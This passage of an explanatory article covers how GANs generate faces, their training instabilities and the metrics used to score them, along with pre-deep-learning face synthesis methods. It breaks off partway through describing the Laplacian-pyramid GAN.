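# Progress in GAN face synthesis from 2014 to StyleGAN

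## How a generative adversarial network makes a face

Between 2014 and 2018, generative adversarial networks (GANs) went from producing small, blurry grey faces to producing megapixel portraits of people who do not exist. A row of sample faces, one for each year, became a standard illustration of fast progress in artificial intelligence.

A GAN is a pair of neural networks. The *generator* turns a list of random numbers, called the latent code, into an image. The *discriminator*, called a critic in some later versions, estimates the probability that an image came from the training photographs and not from the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the method and compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. After training, the discriminator is no longer needed, and the generator makes each new face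 from a new latent code in one pass.

GANs use a second network because nobody can write a formula for "looks like a photograph of a face". In *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (Bauman, 2025), Goodfellow says the idea came out of an argument with fellow students in Montreal. The other students wanted to compare statistics of generated photos with those of real ones, starting with average brightness, then correlations between pairs of pixels, then products over triplets. An image of only a thousand pixels has about 166 million triplets. Goodfellow suggested that a neural network could learn a thousand or so useful features instead. The students replied that training one network was hard enough without training another inside the loop. Goodfellow now says this objection was fair and is a large part of why GANs are no longer the state of the art, although many image systems still use adversarial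 training as a component.

### The training loop

Both networks start with random weights, so the first "faces" are noise. Each round of the 2014 procedure then goes like this:

1. Draw a batch of latent codes, say 100, and run them through the generator to get 100 fake faces.
2. Draw 100 real photographs from the training set.
3. Run all 200 images through the discriminator, and adjust its weights slightly so that its output rises on the photographs and falls on the fakes.
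4. Draw 100 new latent codes and generate new fakes. Hold the discriminator fixed, and adjust the generator's weights slightly so that the discriminator's output on these fakes rises.

The last step works because both networks are differentiable. For each pixel of a fake, calculus can determine whether making it brighter or darker would raise the discriminator's output. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, carries that information back to the generator's weights. The generator never receives a photograph as input and learns about real faces only through the discriminator's gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues thought this might be an advantage, since pieces of the training images are not copied directly into the weights.

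Their algorithm allows several discriminator updates for each generator update. They used one, the cheapest option.

### The objective

In symbols, the two networks play a minimax game over a single quantity $V$:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $x$ is a real photograph, $z$ is a latent code, $G(z)$ is the image the generator makes from it, and $D$ is the discriminator's output. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term is largest when $D$ is 1 for every photograph, and the second when $D$ is 0 for every fake. Training updates the discriminator to increase $V$ and the generator to decrease it.

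Now freeze the generator and ask what the best possible discriminator would output for some image $x$. Write $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ for the density of real photographs at that point and $p_g(x)$ for the density of generated images. The contribution of $x$ to $V$ is $p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))$, which is greatest at

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + p_g(x)}$$

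If an image has a density of 0.3 under the real data and 0.1 under the generator, the best discriminator outputs 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. If the generator matches the data perfectly, the two densities are equal everywhere, and the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for every image because it can only guess which are real.

Substituting $D^*$ into $V$ gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The divergence is zero only when they are identical and never exceeds $\log 2$. In theory, then, the game has exactly one solution, a generator that reproduces the distribution of the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this solution, but only if the discriminator reaches its optimum every round and the updates act on the density $p_g$ itself. Real training updates network weights instead, so the proof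 does not cover it.

### Why the first generator loss stalls

Under the original loss, the generator in practice hardly learns early in training, when it should be learning fastest. Its fakes are still obvious at that stage, and the discriminator might give them a score of 0.01.

The discriminator's last step converts a raw score, the logit, into a probability $D$. The gradient of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to the logit has size $D$, so it vanishes as $D$ approaches 0. To avoid this, "Generative Adversarial Nets" (2014) proposed training the generator to maximise $\log D$ instead, whose gradient has size $1-D$.

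| Discriminator's output on a fake | Gradient size, log(1−D) | Gradient size, log D |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Researchers call the original the saturating loss and the replacement the non-saturating loss. Both train the generator to raise the discriminator's output on fakes, but when that output is 0.01, the replacement's gradient is 99 times stronger. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes the change as a heuristic. Its only purpose is to give each network a strong gradient while that network is losing, and with it a single value function no longer describes the game.

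### Why training is unstable

Ordinary neural network training lowers one loss, and small enough steps reliably lower it. A GAN has two losses, and a step that lowers one can raise the other. Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016), in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, give a toy example in which one player changes $x$ to make $xy$ smaller and the other changes $y$ to make $xy$ larger. The equilibrium is at $x = y = 0$, and gradient steps never reach it. Goodfellow (2016), in the tutorial slides *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, shows that the path is a circle around the equilibrium if the steps are infinitely small and an outward spiral if they are large. With simultaneous steps of size 0.1, the pair is about 64 percent further from the equilibrium after 100 steps than at the start.

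GANs also have a worse problem, which comes from geometry. A 64×64 colour image is a list of 12,288 numbers, or a point in a space of 12,288 dimensions. A generator whose latent code has 100 numbers can reach only a thin sheet in that space, of at most 100 dimensions. Real photographs also seem to lie on thin sheets. Two such sheets will hardly ever coincide over any stretch, just as two curves drawn at random in a room will not. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that in this situation there is a perfect discriminator, which outputs 1 on one sheet and 0 on the other and is flat around almost every point of both. Without a slope, the generator has no direction to move in. The Jensen–Shannon divergence also stays at its maximum however close together the sheets lie, so the theoretical objective would show no improvement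 even if the fakes looked superb.

They checked this on DCGAN, a convolutional GAN from 2015. They trained it for 1, 10 or 25 passes over the data, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator's accuracy reached 100 percent, sometimes in fewer than 50 iterations. Under the saturating loss, the generator's gradient shrank, in the best case by five orders of magnitude after 4,000 iterations. Under the non-saturating loss, the gradient grew instead, except where the DCGAN had already converged. It also became noisier. Updating the generator with those gradients made the samples worse, so the $\log D$ trick prevents the gradient from vanishing but doesn't make training stable.

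Researchers disagreed about what to do when the discriminator overpowers the generator. Arjovsky and Bottou wanted a different measure of distance, one that shrinks smoothly as the distribution of generated images approaches that of real images. Goodfellow advised against weakening the discriminator. He thought its dominance was a good thing because the theory assumes a perfect discriminator.

### Mode collapse

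The best-known failure of GANs is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of image regardless of the latent code. A face generator that collapsed totally would produce the same face every time. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* describes total collapse as rare and partial collapse as common. In partial collapse, the generator produces many images with the same colours or textures, or several views of the same dog.

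Salimans and colleagues explain how a generator's outputs collapse into near-identical faces. The discriminator scores each image separately, so nothing in its gradient pushes the outputs apart. If one sort of face currently scores well, all the outputs move towards it. The discriminator then learns that this face is a fake, and the outputs move elsewhere together without spreading out. Karras, Aila and colleagues (2017), in *Progressive Growing of GANs for Improved Quality, Stability, and Variation*, saw collapses happen within about a dozen batches, usually after the discriminator had overshot and produced exaggerated gradients. Salimans and colleagues proposed minibatch discrimination, which gives the discriminator a measure of how similar each image is to the others in its batch, so that it can detect a batch of near-identical faces.

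There are two accounts of the deeper cause of mode collapse. Arjovsky and Bottou showed that with an optimal discriminator, the non-saturating loss follows a quantity that penalizes implausible images heavily and missing variety hardly at all. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* doubts that the loss is the cause, since GANs with quite different losses also collapse, often to far fewer kinds of image than the loss would favour. It suggests the cause is instead the order in which the two networks are optimized. If the discriminator fully responds to every change in the generator, the best generator covers all the data, but if the generator fully responds to a fixed discriminator, the best generator maps every latent code to the single highest-scoring image. Training that alternates small steps could behave like either case, and in practice it often behaves like the second. The evidence from other losses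 seems hard to dismiss, though it does not rule out that the loss makes collapse worse.

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, dispute the common view that GANs are hard to train. They derived a regularised loss that addresses dropped modes and non-convergence, and proved that training with this loss converges if it starts close enough to the solution. They also removed the old tricks and used more modern networks, and their model beat Nvidia's face generator StyleGAN2 on a standard set of face photographs.

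### Why large faces are harder than small ones

Faces are harder to generate at higher resolution because the discriminator has more detail to check. Any test that works on a 64×64 face also works on a 1024×1024 one, because the discriminator can shrink the large image first. It can also check strands of hair, skin texture and the edges of teeth, so the best possible discriminator does at least as well as it would at low resolution. The generator has to get all of these details right, and must produce about 3.1 million color values instead of 12,288. Karras and colleagues argue that higher resolution drastically amplifies the gradient problem, because the gradient becomes less useful as fakes become easier to tell apart from photographs. Large images also use more memory, which forces smaller batches and makes training even less stable.

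*Conditional Image Synthesis with Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (Odena, Olah and Shlens, 2016) is cited for the claim that higher resolution makes fakes easier to spot, but it tested whether generated images were recognisable, not whether they could be told from real ones, and it used objects rather than faces. Odena and colleagues generated 128×128 images of a thousand kinds of object and counted how often an image classifier recognised the intended object. It did so for 10.1 percent of the images at full size and 5.0 percent after shrinking them to 32×32. For real photographs, the figures were 81 and 24 percent. Real photographs gained far more from the extra pixels than generated images did, which is what one would expect if the fakes fall short in fine detail.

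### Measuring the result: FID

The discriminator's output is no use as a measure of quality, because it depends on how good that particular discriminator is. Since 2017 researchers have mostly used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), from Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. They ran every training image through Inception-v3, a network trained to classify objects, and recorded 2,048 numbers from one of its last layers. They did the same with 50,000 generated images. Each collection then has a mean $m$ and a covariance matrix $C$, which describes how the numbers spread and vary together. With the subscript $w$ for the real images,

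$$\text{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \text{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(C C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

The FID is the squared distance between two bell curves fitted to the two collections, and lower is better. Suppose each image is described by one number instead of 2,048, and the collections have means 0 and 1 and variances 1 and 4. The means contribute $(0-1)^2 = 1$, the spreads contribute $1 + 4 - 2\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 1$, and the FID is 2. The spread term penalizes mode collapse, because a generator that makes one excellent face over and over produces a collection with almost no spread.

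To check FID, Heusel and colleagues used noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to damage photographs from CelebA, a set of 202,599 pictures of celebrities. FID rose steadily as the damage increased.

However, FID measures similarity to one training set, so it measures realism only as far as that set is realistic. A program that replayed the training photographs would score a perfect 0. Some of the CelebA photographs have jagged edges or are out of focus, and Karras and colleagues note that their generator learned to reproduce those flaws. A generator that left them out would tend to score worse. Scores against different datasets are also not necessarily comparable, as *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) warns. Faces pose a further problem because Inception-v3 learned its features from photographs of objects. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) reviews earlier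 findings that FID can mislead on face photographs for this reason, and that it rates diffusion models, newer generators that turn noise into an image in many small steps, lower than human judges do.

Equal drops in FID also don't mean equal visible improvements. One reason is that the formula squares the gap between the means, so narrowing the gap from 10 to 9 lowers FID by 19, while narrowing it from 2 to 1 lowers FID by only 3. Another is that the features come from a network trained to recognise objects, and *Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* (2026) argues that such a network learns to ignore differences in texture and sharpness that people notice.

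FID sometimes gets worse when image quality improves. In *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, Lee and Kim (2026) gave a diffusion model more steps per image. An automatic score of individual image quality improved, but FID rose, which is worse, and two thirds of the rise came from a drift towards simpler, single-object pictures. At the low end, FID seems to stop tracking realism altogether. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that on ImageNet, the standard collection of object photographs, real photographs held back from training score 1.68. Many recent generators score better than that, at around 1.5 or lower, although their images are still clearly distinguishable from real ones.

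## Photorealistic faces before deep learning

When the first GAN faces appeared in 2014, other methods already produced much better ones. A visual effects studio had used a computer-generated face throughout the first 52 minutes of a feature film, with techniques that grew out of increasingly exact measurement of a single real face. Three researchers in London had built on statistical models of how faces vary to write a program that assembled a new colour portrait every second or two.

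### Eigenfaces and active appearance models

A photograph is a list of numbers, so a program can average many faces and measure how each one differs from the average. Eigenfaces, which Sirovich and Kirby proposed in 1987 and Turk and Pentland took up in 1991, did this with grey-scale portraits using principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns of light and dark that account for most of the variation among the faces. Any face is then roughly the average plus some amount of each pattern.

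Faces mixed in this way look ghostly. Egger, Smith and colleagues (2019) explain in *3D Morphable Face Models* that the original method lined up the photographs at only one point, such as the tip of the nose. If one person's eyes are further apart than another's, an equal mixture has two faint pairs of eyes instead of one pair at an intermediate distance. As the mixture changes, features fade in and out instead of moving, and no single number controls the distance between the eyes.

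Active appearance models (1998) removed the ghosting by separating shape from appearance. Researchers located the same landmarks on every photograph, warped the photographs until the landmarks coincided, and modelled both the landmark positions and the warped images. But the models were still two-dimensional. Each covered a small range of head positions and lighting, so covering the full range would have taken many models.

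### The morphable model

In three dimensions, pose and lighting stop being a problem for the statistics, because ordinary graphics software can turn a head or move a lamp. Blanz and Vetter (1999), in *A Morphable Model for the Synthesis of 3D Faces*, therefore built their model from 3D heads. Blanz and Vetter (2003), in *Face Recognition Based on Fitting a 3D Morphable Model*, give the construction in detail:

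1. Scan 100 men and 100 women, aged 18 to 45 and wearing bathing caps, with a laser scanner. At 512 angles around the head and 512 heights, the scanner records the colour of the surface and its distance from a vertical axis.
2. Put the scans into correspondence. An optical flow algorithm, of the sort that tracks movement between video frames, finds for each point on a reference face the matching point on every other face, so that nose tip goes with nose tip. The reference face has 75,972 points. Each person becomes a shape list $S$ of 227,916 coordinates and a texture list $T$ of as many colour values.
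3. Run principal component analysis on the shapes and, separately, on the textures.
4. Make a new face by adding weighted components to the average:

$$S = \bar{s} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \alpha_i s_i \qquad\qquad T = \bar{t} + \sum_{i=1}^{199} \beta_i t_i$$

Here $\bar{s}$ and $\bar{t}$ are the average shape and texture, $s_i$ and $t_i$ are the components, and the weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ determine whose face it is. The weights serve the same purpose as the latent code in a GAN, but a weighted sum, rather than a deep network, turns them into a face.

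The scans also show how much each weight normally varies. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of weight $\alpha_i$, the model gives a shape a probability density proportional to $\exp(-\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \alpha_i^2/\sigma_i^2)$. A face one standard deviation from the average on a single component has 61 percent of the average face's density, and a face three standard deviations away has about 1 percent. The software can use this density to avoid faces that no human has.

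To generate more varied faces from scans of 200 people, Blanz and Vetter divided the face into eyes, nose, mouth and the surrounding area, gave each region its own weights, and blended the borders.

The model could also recover a 3D head from one photograph. The user clicks on about seven points, such as the corners of the eyes, in the photograph and on the reference head. Starting from the average face, the program renders an image, compares it with the photograph, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats. The 2003 version estimates the head's position, the camera's focal length and the direction and colour of the light at the same time. The user can then turn the head, relight it, or change it. In one example from Blanz and Vetter's 1999 paper, a person in a photograph gains weight, loses weight, frowns and smiles. The program learned such attributes from faces that a user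 had rated.

The model left out much of a real head. Blanz and Vetter trimmed the scans at the bathing cap, behind the ears and at the neck, so the model had no hair. Each scan stored one distance per direction, so it could not record the teeth and tongue behind the lips, and the eyes were coloured patches on the same surface as the cheeks. The scanner sampled at vertical intervals of 0.615 mm, too coarse to capture pores. Of the 200 people scanned, one was Asian and the rest were white. Blanz and Vetter thought the model still generalised well to other groups, but said more diverse scans would help.

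Finer scans alone would not have fixed the smoothness. *Visio-lization* (Mohammed, Prince and Kautz, 2009) points out that a weighted sum of many people's faces averages away the hairs of eyebrows and beards, because no two people's hairs lie in the same places. In *Exchanging Faces in Images*, Blanz et al. (2004) put one person's face into another person's photograph but kept the photograph's original hair, marking by hand the strands that fell in front of the face.

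The commercial program FaceGen made this kind of model available to people without a laser scanner. It could turn a photograph into a 3D head or generate a random one. Psychologists used it to produce faces that were human in form but recognisably artificial. Neuroscience News' *Real or Fake?* describes an experiment in which Balas and Tonsager had 45 people judge real faces, with the hair cropped off, and FaceGen versions of them. Eyes and skin mattered about equally for telling the two apart.

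### Visio-lization: new faces from patches of old ones

The morphable model reproduced the overall face accurately but not its fine texture. Texture synthesis, a separate branch of graphics, could extend the fine texture of a sample of grass or cloth by copying small patches that matched at the edges, but copying patches of faces this way produces a jumble of eyes and noses. Mohammed and colleagues, at University College London, combined the two approaches.

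The global half of the method is close to eigenfaces. It learns an average face $\mu$ and eight patterns of variation, the columns of a matrix $F$, from 1,500 face images of 70×70 pixels. To generate a face, the program draws eight random numbers $h$ from a normal distribution and computes $\mu + Fh$. The result clearly looks like one person but is blurry. Adding more patterns reduced the blur but introduced other artefacts.

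The local half supplies the detail. The team marked between 12 and 68 points by hand on each of 2,000 photographs, warped the photographs to a standard layout, and cut them into a grid of overlapping patches. Each grid position had its own library of 24,000 patches, so only nose patches could go in the nose's position. The program fills the grid from the top left, picking each patch at random from the 100 or so that best match those already placed. Used alone, this produces a face that looks right in any small area but changes race, sex or hair colour from one side to the other.

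In the full method, each patch has to match its neighbours and the blurry face underneath. The program takes mirrored patches from the same person, so that the eyes match, and smooths out differences in skin tone. After several weeks of preparatory computing on one processor, it could produce a new face in one or two seconds.

Mohammed and colleagues report that people shown an image for two seconds found it hard to tell the best generated faces from real ones. The test was informal and used selected images, so it is weak evidence of realism. They give better evidence that the faces were new. Colouring each patch by the person it came from showed that the faces were mosaics of many people, down to single eyes and mouths, and the closest training photographs did not resemble them.

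The program's failures were mismatched ears and chins, and smeared hair. It could not make Asian or African faces, or faces with glasses, because the database had too few of them. It also produced poor hybrids when its library mixed frontal faces with profiles, until Mohammed and colleagues sorted the two into separate clusters. They wrote that faces are a fairly easy subject because they always have eyes and a nose, while houses and chairs don't all have the same parts.

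### Measuring one real face: Digital Emily

Visual effects studios, by contrast, needed a particular actor's face, in motion, under the lighting of a particular set. *Creating a Photoreal Digital Actor* (Alexander, Rogers et al., 2009) documents one such project from start to finish. In 2008 the facial animation company Image Metrics and the University of Southern California's Institute for Creative Technologies filmed Emily O'Brien, a soap opera actress, talking on a studio set, then replaced her face in the video with a computer-generated copy.

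The measuring took about 90 minutes. O'Brien sat in a light stage, a rig that surrounds the head with lamps, here 156 white LEDs. For each expression, a pair of still cameras took 15 photographs in under three seconds.

Most of those photographs were used to separate two kinds of reflection. Some light bounces off the surface of the skin as shine, and the rest enters the skin, scatters, and comes out with the skin's colour. Shine keeps its polarisation but scattered light loses it, so with a polarising filter on every lamp, a second filter on the camera could block the shine. Turning that filter by 90 degrees let the shine back in, and subtracting one photograph from the other left only the shine. A renderer needs the two separately because shine shifts as the head or the light moves, but the colour underneath does not.

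The shine also revealed the fine shape of the skin. The team lit the face with brightness that faded from one side to the other, then top to bottom, then front to back. The brightness of the shine at each pixel under these patterns showed where the reflected light came from, and therefore which way that bit of skin faced. The team triangulated the overall shape from projected stripes seen by the two cameras, but it came out too smooth because light scattering under the skin blurs the stripes. Software then used the surface directions to add fine detail to the smooth shape. The finished scans had about three million polygons each, were accurate to 0.1 mm, and showed pores and fine wrinkles.

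To animate the face, the team scanned O'Brien in 33 expressions. Artists reduced her neutral face to a mesh of 4,000 polygons and warped it into each of the other expressions, guided by small dots drawn on her skin. They split these shapes into about 75 controls, such as separate ones for the left, middle and right of a raised brow. Image Metrics' software then set the controls for every frame by analysing video of the performance, and animators corrected the software by supplying example poses. The team also scanned a cast of O'Brien's teeth because they had found that generic teeth made the face noticeably less believable.

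Rendering software simulated the scattering of light in her skin and lit the face with a measurement of the light on the original set. Her hair, ears, neck and body stayed as filmed. Alexander and colleagues list the labour:

| Stage | Time | Staff | Output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scanning | 1.5 hours | 3 technicians | 37 scans |
| Processing the scans | 10 days | 1 artist | 37 cleaned scans |
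| Building the controls | 3 months | 1 artist | about 75 shapes |
| Animation | 2 weeks | 2 animators | 90 seconds |
| Rendering and compositing | 3 months | 1 artist | 1920×1080 video |

That comes to more than seven person-months for a minute and a half of one woman's face, not counting the work of inventing the equipment. Alexander, Rogers and colleagues' *The Digital Emily Project* credits about 25 people, including the actress and the publicists. Alexander and colleagues expected a second attempt to take much less work.

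They write that viewers generally accepted the face as real, but report no controlled test. Peter Plantec, a columnist who counted himself among the toughest critics of face capture, said the project had bridged the uncanny valley, the unease that almost-human faces provoke. The conditions were favourable, though. fxguide's *The art of digital faces at ICT* (2013) notes that the video never showed her in a tight close-up and that the computer did not have to render her in real time.

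### Digital doubles in feature films

Films had used digital faces for some years by then, mostly at a distance. The second and third *Matrix* films (2003) needed many copies of one actor for the fight scenes, and the effects team built them from face casts scanned down to the pores. Alexander and colleagues judge the still renderings notably realistic, but the films showed the animated faces in fairly wide shots, and their skin was less convincing. For *Spider-Man 2* (2004), four film cameras in an earlier light stage photographed the two lead actors under light from 480 directions. The digital doubles appeared in about 40 shots, and their faces moved little except when they were far from the camera.

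*Beowulf* (2007) used digital faces in every scene, but they were made without detailed scans of each actor making many expressions. Still frames could look impressive, but the skin seemed waxy, and a critic at *Variety* compared the characters to shop-window mannequins.

According to Alexander and colleagues, *The Curious Case of Benjamin Button* (2008) was the first feature film with a photorealistic virtual human character. For the first 52 minutes, the title character is an old man with Brad Pitt's features. Nobody could scan Pitt at 70, so a make-up artist sculpted an aged version of his head in silicone, and a light stage recorded how the sculpture reflected light. A separate system used glow-in-the-dark make-up to capture the shapes of Pitt's own expressions. The effects studio Digital Domain merged the two, animated the result from video of Pitt acting each scene, and fitted it onto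 the bodies of slight, elderly actors. The film won the Academy Award for visual effects. The character reportedly took more than 200 person-years of work.

By 2013 the Institute for Creative Technologies and the games company Activision had made a face that ran in real time. In *Digital Ira*, Alexander, Fyffe and colleagues built it from light-stage scans of an actor in fixed expressions and animated it with video from seven cameras.

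### Whether people could tell rendered faces from photographs

Experiments are better evidence of realism than critics' praise, and the most useful ones came from forensics. After a US Supreme Court ruling in 2002, defendants charged with possessing child abuse images could claim that the images were computer-generated, and juries often had to judge by eye.

In *Assessing and Improving the Identification of Computer-Generated Portraits*, Holmes, Banks and Farid (2016) collected 30 high-quality rendered portraits, made between 2013 and 2015, from sites where graphics artists post their work. They paired each with a photograph of a person of similar age, sex, race and pose, and equalised brightness and contrast. They recruited 250 people online. Each saw all 60 images once, at sizes from 100 to 600 pixels, and had to look for at least three seconds before judging whether an image was rendered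 or photographed. Participants also had to name the sex of each person shown, which let the researchers discard anyone clicking at random.

A simple percentage would mislead here, because someone who always answers "photograph" scores 100 percent on photographs without being able to tell anything apart. Holmes and colleagues used two measures from signal detection theory instead. Let $H$ be the share of renderings that a person correctly identifies and $F$ the share of photographs that the person wrongly calls renderings. Sensitivity is

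$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. Someone who only guesses has $H = F$ and a $d'$ of 0. The second measure, $\beta$, is the bias, and values above 1 mean a leaning towards "photograph".

Holmes and colleagues compared their results with those of Farid and Bravo, who in 2012 had tested people on faces rendered before 2010. The percentages in this table are what a single observer with the given $d'$ and $\beta$ would score:

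| Faces shown | d′ | β | Renderings identified | Photographs identified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rendered before 2010 | 2.46 | 2.37 | 81% | 94% |
| Rendered 2013–2015 | 1.64 | 2.46 | 61% | 91% |
| Rendered 2013–2015, after training | 1.73 | 1.51 | 73% | 87% |

By the time of the first GAN samples, untrained people would mistake about four in ten of the best rendered portraits for photographs. Detection had dropped a lot since 2010, though some of the drop could come from the choice of images, which differed between the two experiments. Image size had little effect, with a $d'$ of 1.45 at 100 pixels and 1.68 at 600, so whatever gave the renderings away was still visible in a thumbnail.

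Participants trained by looking at 20 labelled examples. In a new group of 250 people, this changed the bias much more than the sensitivity, so it mostly taught people to say "rendered" more often. Holmes and colleagues regard even the trained scores as a lower limit, because participants earned 50 cents however well they did and usually answered within five seconds. Some people were also far better than others, with 12 percent having a $d'$ above 2.5 without any training. *Identifying Computer-Generated Portraits* (Mader, Banks and Farid, 2017) described people as still fairly good at the task. All these results are for still portraits from the neck up, which are easier to render convincingly than a whole person interacting with others.

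### What was left for GANs to improve

| Method | Realism | Can it make a new person? | Labour | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morphable model, FaceGen | Smooth, visibly artificial, no real hair | Yes, from new weights | Little, once someone has scanned 200 heads | Pose, light, expression, body weight |
| Visio-lization | Best examples hard to spot in two seconds | Yes | 1–2 seconds a face, after hand-marking 2,000 photographs | Repainting of chosen regions, smiles |
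| Digital double | Convincing in medium shots | Only if an artist designs one | Months to hundreds of person-years | Nearly complete |
| First GAN, 2014 | Small, grey, blurry | Yes | One pass through a network | None by name |

A studio could make a superb digital double of someone who had sat in a light stage, but it needed a sculptor to create a face that belonged to nobody alive. The first GAN could generate thousands of such faces from random numbers, without that labour. In 2014 its faces were far less realistic than rendered ones, and GANs took years to catch up. Its faces were also harder to control, because no entry in the latent code had an agreed meaning such as "turn the head" or "smile".

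Visio-lization could already generate new faces, in colour and with hair, five years before the first GAN. It needed almost no labour per face, which makes the GAN's advance look smaller. But it could only rearrange pieces of skin and hair from existing photographs, and its design depended on knowing where the nose would be in the picture. A GAN's training procedure contains no rules about facial features, so researchers could use it with more photographs, larger networks or a different subject without first working out how the parts of that subject fit together.

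## From dense to convolutional networks, 2014 to 2016

The faces in the 2014 GAN paper are greyscale and measure 48 by 48 pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the Toronto Face Database, which merges several collections of facial expressions. *Deep Facial Expression Recognition* (2018) counts 112,234 images in the database, of which 4,178 have an expression label such as anger or surprise.

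Both networks were fully connected, or dense, which means every unit in a layer has its own weight for every unit in the layer before. A dense network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. If someone scrambled the pixels of every training photograph in the same way, the network would learn just as well. It also has to learn to draw an edge separately at each position. The number of weights also grows quickly with image size. With 1,000 units in the last hidden layer, the output layer needs 2.3 million weights for a 48×48 grey image and 3.1 billion for a 1024×1024 colour image.

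Convolutional networks avoid these problems and were already standard for recognising objects in 2014. Goodfellow and colleagues used one on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs of objects, but generated their faces with a dense network.

Goodfellow and colleagues (2014) described the printed samples as "fair random draws, not cherry-picked", and put the nearest training photograph beside some of them to show that the network had not memorised its data. This check catches only crude copying. When Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) shifted small photographs by two pixels in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, a barely visible change, the nearest training image by pixel distance was no longer the original.

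### A score that blurry averages can win

FID did not exist yet, so Goodfellow and colleagues scored their faces by likelihood, meaning how probable the model makes real photographs that it has not seen. A GAN can produce images but cannot compute their probability. They therefore used a Parzen window, which puts a small bell curve around each of $N$ generated images $y_i$ and adds the curves up:

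$$\hat{p}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{N}(x;\, y_i,\, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $x$ is a held-out photograph and $\sigma$ is the width of the curves, chosen using separate validation images. The score is the average of $\log \hat{p}(x)$, measured in nats, and higher is better.

The GAN scored 2057 ± 26 on faces. A stacked contractive autoencoder, an older kind of network that learns to compress and reconstruct images, scored 2110 ± 50. The gap of 53 is smaller than the combined standard error of about 56, so the two were roughly level. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that their samples were competitive with those of the better existing models. They warned that the Parzen estimate is noisy and works poorly in high dimensions, but used it because they knew of nothing better.

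The warning turned out to be justified within a year. Two groups independently replaced the discriminator with a fixed formula, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). For real images $x, x'$ and generated images $y, y'$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')]$$

where $k$ is a similarity that is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as they get further apart. To make this small, the generator has to move its images close to real ones, because of the middle term, and keep them apart from each other, because of the last. There is only one network and one loss, so none of the instability that comes from two networks chasing each other.

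In *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) reported a score of 2283 ± 39 on the Toronto faces, far above the GAN's. They also wrote that their samples were clearly distinguishable from the training data. In *Generative Moment Matching Networks*, Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015) reported 2085 ± 25 when generating pixels, and 2204 ± 20 when using the same method to generate an autoencoder's compressed codes.

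| Model | Digits (MNIST) | Toronto faces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deep belief network | 138 | 1909 ± 66 |
| Stacked contractive autoencoder | 121 | 2110 ± 50 |
| Deep generative stochastic network | 214 | 1890 ± 29 |
| GAN | 225 | 2057 ± 26 |
| Moment matching, Li and colleagues | 147 | 2085 ± 25 |
| Moment matching with autoencoder, Li and colleagues | 282 | 2204 ± 20 |
| MMD network, Dziugaite and colleagues | 315 | 2283 ± 39 |
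| Real training images | 243 | |
| Cluster averages of training images | 313 | |

The high scores reflect how the networks were trained and tuned. With the usual choice of $k$, the middle term of the MMD is a sum of bell curves centred on generated images and evaluated at real images, which is almost the Parzen formula. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that their network, unlike the GAN, was in effect training on something close to the test. Li and colleagues also tuned their network sizes and learning rates to maximise the Parzen score on validation images.

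The last two rows of the table, from Theis and colleagues, show a more serious problem, which is that the measure does not track realism. They grouped the training digits into 10,000 clusters, averaged each cluster, and submitted the averages as if a model had generated them. The averages scored 313, while real digits scored 243. The measure likely rewards blur because its bell curves depend on squared distance. If the images in a cluster scatter around their centre with variance $s^2$, a new image from that cluster lies at an average squared distance of about $s^2$ from the centre but $2s^2$ from another randomly chosen member.

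Even an exact likelihood would not have shown which faces looked best. Theis and colleagues consider a good model altered to output pure noise 99 times out of 100. Its log-likelihood falls by at most $\log 100$, or 4.61 nats, which is well below the standard error of 26 on the GAN's face score. The 2014 scores are therefore no evidence of how the faces looked, and the best evidence is the printed samples. Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, called the images from the original GAN noisy and incomprehensible.

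### The Laplacian-pyramid GAN

One way to get larger images was to avoid generating them all at once. Denton, Chintala and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Generative Image Models using a Laplacian Pyramid of Adversarial Networks*, split the job by scale, with a separate GAN for each. To generate a 64×64 image, their system, LAPGAN, works as follows:

1. A first generator turns random numbers into an 8×8 image.
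2. Ordinary software enlarges it to 16×16, which leaves it blurry.
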